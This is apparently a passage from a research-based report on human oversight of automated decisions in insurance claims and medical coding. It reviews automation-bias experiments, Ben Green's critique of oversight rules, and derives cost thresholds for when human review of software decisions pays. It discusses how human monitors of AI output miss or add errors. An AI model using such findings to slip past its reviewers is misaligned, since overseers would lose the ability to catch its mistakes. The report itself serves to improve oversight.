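*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own impressions. If a radiologist's finding and a program's finding are both based on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent findings.

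In a 2023 version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the researchers concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give a case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested that idea on members of the public who judged whether factual statements were true. Participants saw a probability for each statement from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had calibrated against known answers. In the first stage, the researchers measured how often 1,501 participants were right at each probability. The software should decide a case alone wherever it would be right more often than the participant.

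| Software's probability that the statement is true | Right if one simply follows the software | Participants who saw the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants therefore improved the results when the software's confidence was low and made them slightly worse when it was high. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the software rated it certain to be true than when it gave even odds.

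In the second stage, participants were right 69 percent of the time without the software's probability and 72 percent with it. When the software decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest, accuracy rose to 75 percent, compared with 73 percent for the software alone. Showing people the probability in the cases they decided made no measurable difference.

These results support sending uncertain cases to a person, provided the software's confidence is reliable. They also go out of date quickly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, people would still be sent some of the statements but would add almost nothing to overall accuracy.

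Software can also withhold its advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives, meaning conditions that the clinicians missed. An insurer that tried it would need to check whether reviewers take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong.

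### What changes the detection rate

There is little experimental evidence that giving reviewers more time helps them catch automated errors. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. They measured an automation bias rate of 7 percent, counting correct estimates that the experts abandoned after wrong advice. Time pressure did not raise that rate, though it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on the wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), apparently a fuller account of the same experiment, suggests that there may have been too few cases of automation bias to detect an effect. The result does not show that the 1.2 seconds per case reported at Cigna is enough time for review.

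The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if fixing it took extra work. Reviewers face the same obstacle when they have to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it.

Rare errors are probably harder to catch, but none of these experiments compared reviewers' performance at different error rates. The best evidence comes from a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations contained planted errors, far more than a claims reviewer would normally see. Airport security staff face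 a similar problem, and their scanners sometimes insert images of fictional weapons to keep them alert. An insurer could plant errors in the same way, as long as it removed them before any decision reached a patient.

It isn't clear that reviewers do better when they reach their own view before seeing the software's, though they are often advised to. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In an earlier experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), which is more informative about errors, veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Having reviewers answer first may therefore raise both the detection rate and the false correction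 rate.

Explanations have done little to protect reviewers from bad advice. When Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model, diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, the drop was still 9.1 points, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

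Citations that seem to support an automated error can make reviewers more likely to accept it. When the dermatology software contradicted a physician who was right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the citations seemed to support the software, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the errors that seemed to have support may also have been more persuasive for other reasons. Reviewers could be misled in the same way when software denies a claim and quotes a real coverage rule that doesn't apply to the patient.

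A warning about a particular recommendation looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other physicians. The trial didn't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the rating, and the rating will mislead reviewers whenever the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

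Experienced reviewers catch more errors but still miss many. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists saw 40 suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent. When it was right, all groups were right about 80 percent of the time. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the United States Military Academy at West Point had about 60 percent lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy items in an identification task. Neither study shows that training would produce the same improvement, since experienced people and those who enter West Point differ from others in many ways. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on the subject and still did worse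 when the advice was wrong.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, final version 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed about 40 policies that require such oversight. Drawing on earlier evidence on how well people oversee algorithms, he argued that people can't do what these policies ask of them. He concluded that the policies legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a program it knows to be unreliable and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. If something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the people who chose the program.

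Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

Reviewers can serve purposes other than catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several in their law review article *Humans in the Loop*, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity and having someone to hold responsible. A patient may value talking to a doctor who can explain a denial, even if the doctor rarely reverses one. But a rule whose stated purpose is to prevent wrong denials still fails at that purpose if reviewers don't catch them, and a doctor who hasn't read the file can't explain much about a denial.

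Another reply is that some people do improve on algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. But it also cites work by Stevenson and Doleac showing that defendants' race and employment status predicted when judges departed from the algorithm in sentencing, so giving people more discretion can also introduce errors.

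The later experiments support Green's case against rules that require only a person's presence, but not the broader claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Dermatologists caught a third of the software's errors, and laypeople improved on GPT-4o when its confidence was low. His point about legitimacy fits Cigna and UnitedHealth, which both cited their physicians' role when defending themselves in court. Early rulings went against them on that point, so a human signature doesn't always shield a company. Green's proposed test would still fill a gap in laws such as California's, which require a clinician's review but no proof that it works.

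### How far the results apply to coding and claims

Professionals doing familiar work may be less prone to automation bias than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. A claims nurse who has handled back surgery for ten years could therefore catch more automated errors than a volunteer.

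But other differences suggest that reviewers at work would catch fewer errors than those in the experiments. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than many claims reviewers get. They also had no employer who might penalize them for disagreeing with the software, as the plaintiffs allege happened at UnitedHealth. And written test cases usually contain the facts needed to answer them, while a claims file may be missing a letter that would change the result. The finding that background information helped radiologists more than AI predictions did is a good reason to spend review time obtaining missing records.

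The closest thing to evidence from real claims work is the WISeR pilot in Texas. Physicians there may have reversed more than half of the software's initial refusals, but the figures don't give the share of the software's errors that they caught.

The dermatologists caught 34 percent of the errors, and even the most experienced mammographers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These rates can't simply be applied to a hospital or insurer, but an insurer that hasn't tested its own reviewers has no good reason to assume they catch more than about half of wrong denials.

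Coders can legitimately disagree, so a test should plant only codes that no competent coder could defend, such as respiratory failure in a patient whose breathing and oxygen levels were normal throughout the stay. The experimenter should also delete some correct codes from the software's list to see whether coders notice omissions, which made up more than half of the mismatches in Optum's sample of older discharge summaries.

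## Calculating the minimum amount of review

An insurer can calculate whether reviewing a decision is worth the cost if it knows how often its software is wrong, what share of those errors its reviewers catch, and what errors and reviews cost. For example, a review that catches half the errors may be worth paying for on a $4,000 operation but not on a $20 blood test.

### The break-even error rate

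The calculation needs six quantities. The values in the last column are assumptions, chosen to show how it works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the automated decision is wrong | Compared with the threshold |
| d | Detection rate | 0.6 |
| f | False correction rate | 0.02 |
| L | Cost of an error that nobody corrects | $400 |
| M | Cost of a false correction | $400 |
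| c | Cost of one review | $5 |

A review saves money only if the decision is wrong and the reviewer catches the error, so its average saving is p·d·L. Its cost is the reviewer's time plus the damage from right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review pays when

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + c

Collecting the terms that contain p gives the threshold:

p > (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M)

In the example, this is ($5 + $8) / ($240 + $8), or about 5 percent. The insurer should review any group of decisions in which the software is wrong more often than that.

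The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerned pattern-recognition machines that can decline to classify doubtful cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) summarizes his rule, which is that the machine should decline when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from declining. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that this rule assumes whoever takes over the case is always right. Under that assumption, d = 1 and f = 0, so the threshold is c/L, which is $5/$400, or 1.25 percent. Allowing for realistic reviewers quadruples it.

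*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar rule that includes the errors remaining after review. It also shows that, however unreliable the software is, review is not worthwhile when c is greater than d·L, in the notation used here. For example, if a review of a claim for a $20 blood test costs $12.50 and catches 60 percent of errors, it saves an average of at most $12, even when the software is certain to be wrong.

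The threshold also depends on which mistake the software might make. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. In the paper's main scenario, missing a dangerous day costs 100 times as much as an expert's review, while a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. If the expert is always right, she should check a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 percent, but a "dangerous" one only when that chance exceeds 33 percent. An insurer likewise needs separate thresholds for approvals and denials.

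Many insurers have a fixed number of reviewers and can't review every case above the threshold. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that if reviewers are perfect and all errors matter equally, these insurers should choose the cases in which the software's probability is nearest 50 percent. When some errors cost more than others, Yu and colleagues' method of ranking cases by expected saving is better. With the example's reviewers, checking a $4,000 claim with a 10 percent chance of error saves a net $163, while checking a $100 claim with a 40 percent chance saves about $18, so the reviewer should check the $4,000 claim first, even though the software is much less likely to be wrong about it.

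### Why weak reviewers don't make software safer

If the detection rate in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the threshold rises from about 5 percent to about 27 percent. Software with a 10 percent error rate is then below the threshold, and an executive might conclude that it can safely run without review. The table shows the results for 1,000 of the software's decisions and adds the option of having a person decide each case without the software, at an assumed cost of $20 and an error rate of 4 percent.

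| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors | Cost of staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 100 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Software and a reviewer with d = 0.6 | 58 | $23,200 | $5,000 | $28,200 |
| Software and a reviewer with d = 0.1 | 108 | $43,200 | $5,000 | $48,200 |
| A person without the software | 40 | $16,000 | $20,000 | $36,000 |

The weak reviewer corrects ten errors and introduces 18, so the insurer pays $5,000 and ends up with eight more errors. Dropping the review would save money, but the software would still make 100 errors. If the insurer can't find better reviewers, its best option here is to stop using the software for these decisions.

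Review can also do harm even when it costs nothing, because of false corrections. If c is zero and L equals M, the threshold becomes f/(d + f), or about 3 percent in the example. For the dermatologists who caught 34 percent of the software's errors and changed 10 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, it would be about 24 percent. The software in that experiment was wrong only 12.5 percent of the time, so the dermatologists added more errors than they removed. Yu and colleagues express the same condition in terms of accuracy, saying that reviewing a group of cases reduces errors only if the reviewers are more accurate than the software on those cases.

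The detection rate also depends on how much work the reviewer does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on AI-written drafts with planted defects. The reviewer caught none of the defects when allowed no lookups of source material, 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three and 100 percent with nine. Each figure comes from only 25 defective drafts, and human reviewers may perform differently.

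Suppose a human reviewer followed the same pattern, each lookup cost $5 and each error cost $400. At a 5 percent error rate, the first lookup would save $6.40 on average, more than its cost. The other eight would save $13.60 but cost $40. At a 20 percent error rate, those eight would save $54.40, so the full check would be worthwhile. An insurer therefore has to decide both which cases to review and how thoroughly to review them.

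### A coding example

Coding an outpatient chart took an average of 3.59 minutes in December 2015, according to 3M's *How are my numbers?*, which used data from the company's coding software. If a coder costs $40 an hour including benefits, each chart costs about $2.40. The timing data is old, and checking codes proposed by software may be faster than coding from scratch.

A wrong code can lead an insurer to deny the claim. Premier's *Claims Adjudication Costs Providers $25.7 Billion*, based on a survey covering 280 hospitals, puts the average cost of contesting a denied claim at $57.23 in 2023. Premier sells services meant to reduce denials, so it benefits if denials look expensive. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Denial rework costs providers roughly $118 per claim* reports a higher estimate, from an analysis of 2016 claims.

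If every wrong code led to a denial that cost $57.23 to contest, and the coder had d = 0.6 and f = 0.02, review would save money at error rates above about 10 percent. But many wrong codes don't lead to a denial. If only one in four did, the average error would cost about $14 and the threshold would rise to 30 percent.

The same 3.59 minutes are much more valuable when the code determines a Medicare Advantage payment. If an unsupported diagnosis brings in $2,000 that the plan isn't entitled to, the threshold is about 3.4 percent, based on the government's loss. A plan that considered only its own finances would count the $2,000 as a gain unless it expected an audit.

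Inpatient records take longer to code, but more money depends on them. Under a draft policy, the University of Toledo expects its coders to complete two inpatient records an hour, so each record would cost $20 at the same wage. If a coding error changed the payment for a stay by $3,000, review would pay for itself when the error rate was above about 4 percent. The Taiwanese software got every code right in at most 20 percent of cases. Many of its errors would not have changed the payment, but if even one stay in ten had an error that did, a coder's review would easily pay for itself.

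### A denial example

The Cigna calculation assumed that reviewing a medical necessity denial takes five minutes at $150 an hour, which costs $12.50. Premier's *Private Payers Retain Profits by Refusing or Delaying Legitimate Medical Claims* reports that the average denial in its earlier survey involved charges of at least $14,000. Those charges are hospitals' list prices, and insurers pay far less. Becker's Hospital Review cites an average reimbursement rate of 29 percent, which would make the payment about $4,000.

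Premier reports that insurers spend $40 to $50 on each submission in a dispute and that hospitals average three rounds, so a contested denial costs the insurer about $135. It costs the hospital $57.23, and clinicians' time may add to that. *Claims denials are costing hospitals nearly $20B per year*, from Becker's Hospital Review, cites an American Medical Association estimate that this time costs $13.23 for a general inpatient stay and $51.20 for inpatient surgery.

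A clinic that only has to resubmit a prior authorization request spends much less. HIT Consultant (2017) reported that a manual request cost $7.50 and took 20 minutes of staff time, while an electronic one cost $1.89 and took six minutes. CAQH (2026), an industry group that tracks administrative costs, estimated that sending a request electronically saves 15 minutes.

The calculation assumes that patients appeal 11.5 percent of wrong denials and win every appeal. That percentage is the appeal rate for all Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials. The calculation also assumes that d = 0.6, f = 0.02 and a wrongly approved claim costs $4,000. Under these assumptions, the threshold depends mostly on whose losses the insurer counts.

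| Losses counted | Average cost of a wrong denial (L) | Error rate above which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's, less the payments it avoids | −$3,524 | None |
| The insurer's dispute costs only | $16 | None |
| Dispute costs of the insurer and hospital | $22 | 99% |
| Those costs and the patient's loss of care worth $4,000 | $3,562 | 4% |
| Those costs and harm to the patient worth $10,000 | $8,872 | 2% |

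Reviewing denials never saves the insurer money, whatever the error rate, because correcting a denial means paying the claim. If the patient's loss is also counted, review is justified once the error rate reaches about 4 percent. The inspector general found a 13 percent error rate in Medicare Advantage denials. At that rate, a five-minute review would save patients, hospitals and the insurer a combined $196 per case on average.

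A longer review could save more. If the physician spent 15 minutes on each case and caught 80 percent of wrong denials instead of 60 percent, the review would cost $37.50, but the net saving would rise to about $263. The gain in detection is hypothetical, so the insurer would need to test whether the extra time produced it.

The appeal rate has a large effect on these results. Hospitals told Premier that insurers eventually paid 68.6 percent of the claims they had first denied. If the same share of wrong denials were reversed, patients would bear fewer losses and the threshold would be about 10 percent. Raising the estimate of the hospital's costs from $57.23 to $118 would have a much smaller effect, adding about $7 to the average cost of a wrong denial.

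The $4,000 and $10,000 values for the patient are assumptions. Premier surveyed hospitals about money and didn't measure pain, lost earnings or worsening illness. It found that each round of a dispute takes 45 to 60 days, so three rounds could last about five months. During that time, a patient who has already been treated might worry about a bill, while one whose treatment depends on the result could become much sicker.

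### Estimating the software's error rate

The remaining quantity, p, has to come from a blind check of an audit sample. An insurer that finds no errors in a random sample of 300 decisions can be 95 percent confident only that the true error rate is below about 1 percent. If 1 percent of all decisions were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time.

Lonkar gives the general formula for the upper limit on the error rate after n independent cases with no errors. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. It takes 59 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 5 percent, and about 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

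Most audits will find some errors, and the insurer then needs enough cases to estimate how common they are. For an error rate near p and a margin of e on either side, the number of cases is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

If the error rate is near 5 percent, the insurer needs to audit about 456 cases to estimate it to within 2 percentage points. If auditors found errors in 23 of them, the true rate would probably be between 3 and 7 percent. Estimating it to within 1 point would take about 1,825 cases.

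If the software's error rate is estimated at 3 to 7 percent, it could be on either side of a 5 percent threshold, but this often matters little. With the first example's figures, review loses $5.56 per case if the true error rate is 3 percent, loses 60 cents if it is 5 percent, and gains $4.36 if it is 7 percent. Checking the additional 1,369 cases would cost an insurer with 2,000 such cases a year more than it could save, but it would be well worth it for an insurer with two million.

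These numbers apply to one kind of decision at a time. An insurer that wants a separate estimate for each of ten specialties needs about 456 cases from each. The cases also have to be independent. Lonkar warns that treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent makes an audit look more precise than it is, and the same is true of claims from one clinic. If the 300 error-free cases came from 30 clinics with ten cases each, and errors within a clinic were moderately correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), the 300 cases would provide only as much information as about 158 independent ones. The upper limit would then be about 1.9 percent instead of 1 percent.

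If auditors wrongly fault 2 percent of correct decisions, perfect software will appear to have a 2 percent error rate. A second expert should therefore settle each disagreement between the auditor and the software. In medical coding, the expert should reject only codes that the patient's record can't support.

The sample must include approvals that no person reviewed. Suppose software approves 8,000 requests by itself and sends 2,000 harder ones to clinicians. If 2 percent of the automatic approvals are wrong, the insurer has made 160 mistakes that an audit of the clinicians' cases would never find. Applying the error rate from the clinicians' cases to the automatic approvals would also be misleading, and might lead the insurer to review thousands of those approvals unnecessarily.

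For cases that people reviewed, the auditor has to compare the right answer with both the software's original recommendation and the final decision. The first comparison gives p, and the two together give the detection and false correction rates. If the insurer records only the final decision, it can't tell how much of the accuracy is due to the software and how much to the reviewers. Life insurers' random holdouts have a similar gap, because they leave out the applicants whom the software refused.

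### Checking confidence scores against outcomes

An average error rate hides large differences between cases, and many insurers use the software's confidence score to decide which cases to review. With a 5 percent threshold, the natural policy is to release decisions that score above 0.95 and review the rest, but this works only if the scores are calibrated.

Suppose 10,000 decisions have scores of about 0.97. If 97 percent of them are right, the insurer should release them without review. If only 90 percent are right, reviewing them would save $11.80 each with the first example's figures, or $118,000 in total. To check the scores, the insurer has to sort audited decisions into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share that were right. It should repeat the check for each important type of case, because overconfidence on spinal surgery can cancel out underconfidence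 on X-rays when the two are combined.

Lonkar adds that the score has to cover whatever is being decided on. A hospital that releases whole claims needs to know the chance that every important code on a claim is right, which can be far lower than the score for each code.

A more elaborate measure of risk won't necessarily help. Yu and colleagues trained a separate program to predict when their salmon model would be wrong. It ranked risky days slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but the resulting policy sent 44 percent of days to the expert and had a loss of 0.567 review units a day, compared with 31 percent and 0.416 for Chow's rule. An insurer should therefore compare routing methods by what they would have cost on past cases. It should also choose the cut-off on one set of cases and test it on another, because testing on the same cases would make the cut-off look better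 than it is.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some losses have no agreed price. An insurer can estimate the cost of a repeated scan, but it can't put a dollar figure on a retired mailman's four extra weeks of severe pain. Adding up dollars also counts a $400 loss the same for an insurer as for a patient who can't pay her rent.

Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives when the costs are hard to compare. An insurer can set a maximum error rate for unreviewed decisions and let the software decide as many cases as it can within that limit. Or it can fix the share of cases that people will review and minimize the errors in the rest. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the software decides the cases with the lowest expected loss, up to a cut-off. Someone still has to choose the limit, but a regulator may find it easier to defend "no more than 1 percent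 of unreviewed decisions" than a dollar value for pain. Lonkar would require the upper end of the audit's estimate of the error rate to meet the limit, so an insurer with a 1 percent limit would need about 300 audited cases without an error before letting any go unreviewed.

An insurer can't use a low error rate or a high threshold to justify skipping a review that the law requires. California, for example, requires a clinician to decide a medical necessity denial even if the software is right 99.9 percent of the time. The insurer can still use the calculation to decide how much time and training to give its reviewers.

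The formula also treats each error as a separate event, although software can repeat one mistake thousands of times. If a faulty rule affects one claim in 500, an insurer with a million claims a year will make 2,000 identical errors, costing $800,000 at $400 each. A random audit of 300 claims has a 55 percent chance of missing all of them. But a reviewer who notices one and gets the rule corrected prevents the rest, so her review may be worth far more than the $400 in the formula. Insurers need a way for reviewers to report suspected patterns, and someone with authority to suspend a faulty rule.

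An audit's results apply only to the software and cases it covered. After a vendor replaces the model, 300 error-free decisions by the old version don't establish how often the new one makes mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to reduce retesting. They estimated how people would perform with a newer model by combining its confidence scores with the results of their earlier fact-checking experiment, without repeating the experiment. This method assumes that people respond to a given score as they did before, but claims reviewers could become less attentive as errors become rarer.

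An unchanged model can still misjudge its risk on new kinds of cases. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to ten other river stations, it could underestimate its own risk. A separate check flagged every day as unlike the training data and sent it to the expert. Sending every day to the expert was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the expert was always right and had unlimited time. An insurer that takes over another company's members or changes its coverage rules may need to review every adverse decision until it has audited enough new cases to recalculate the threshold.
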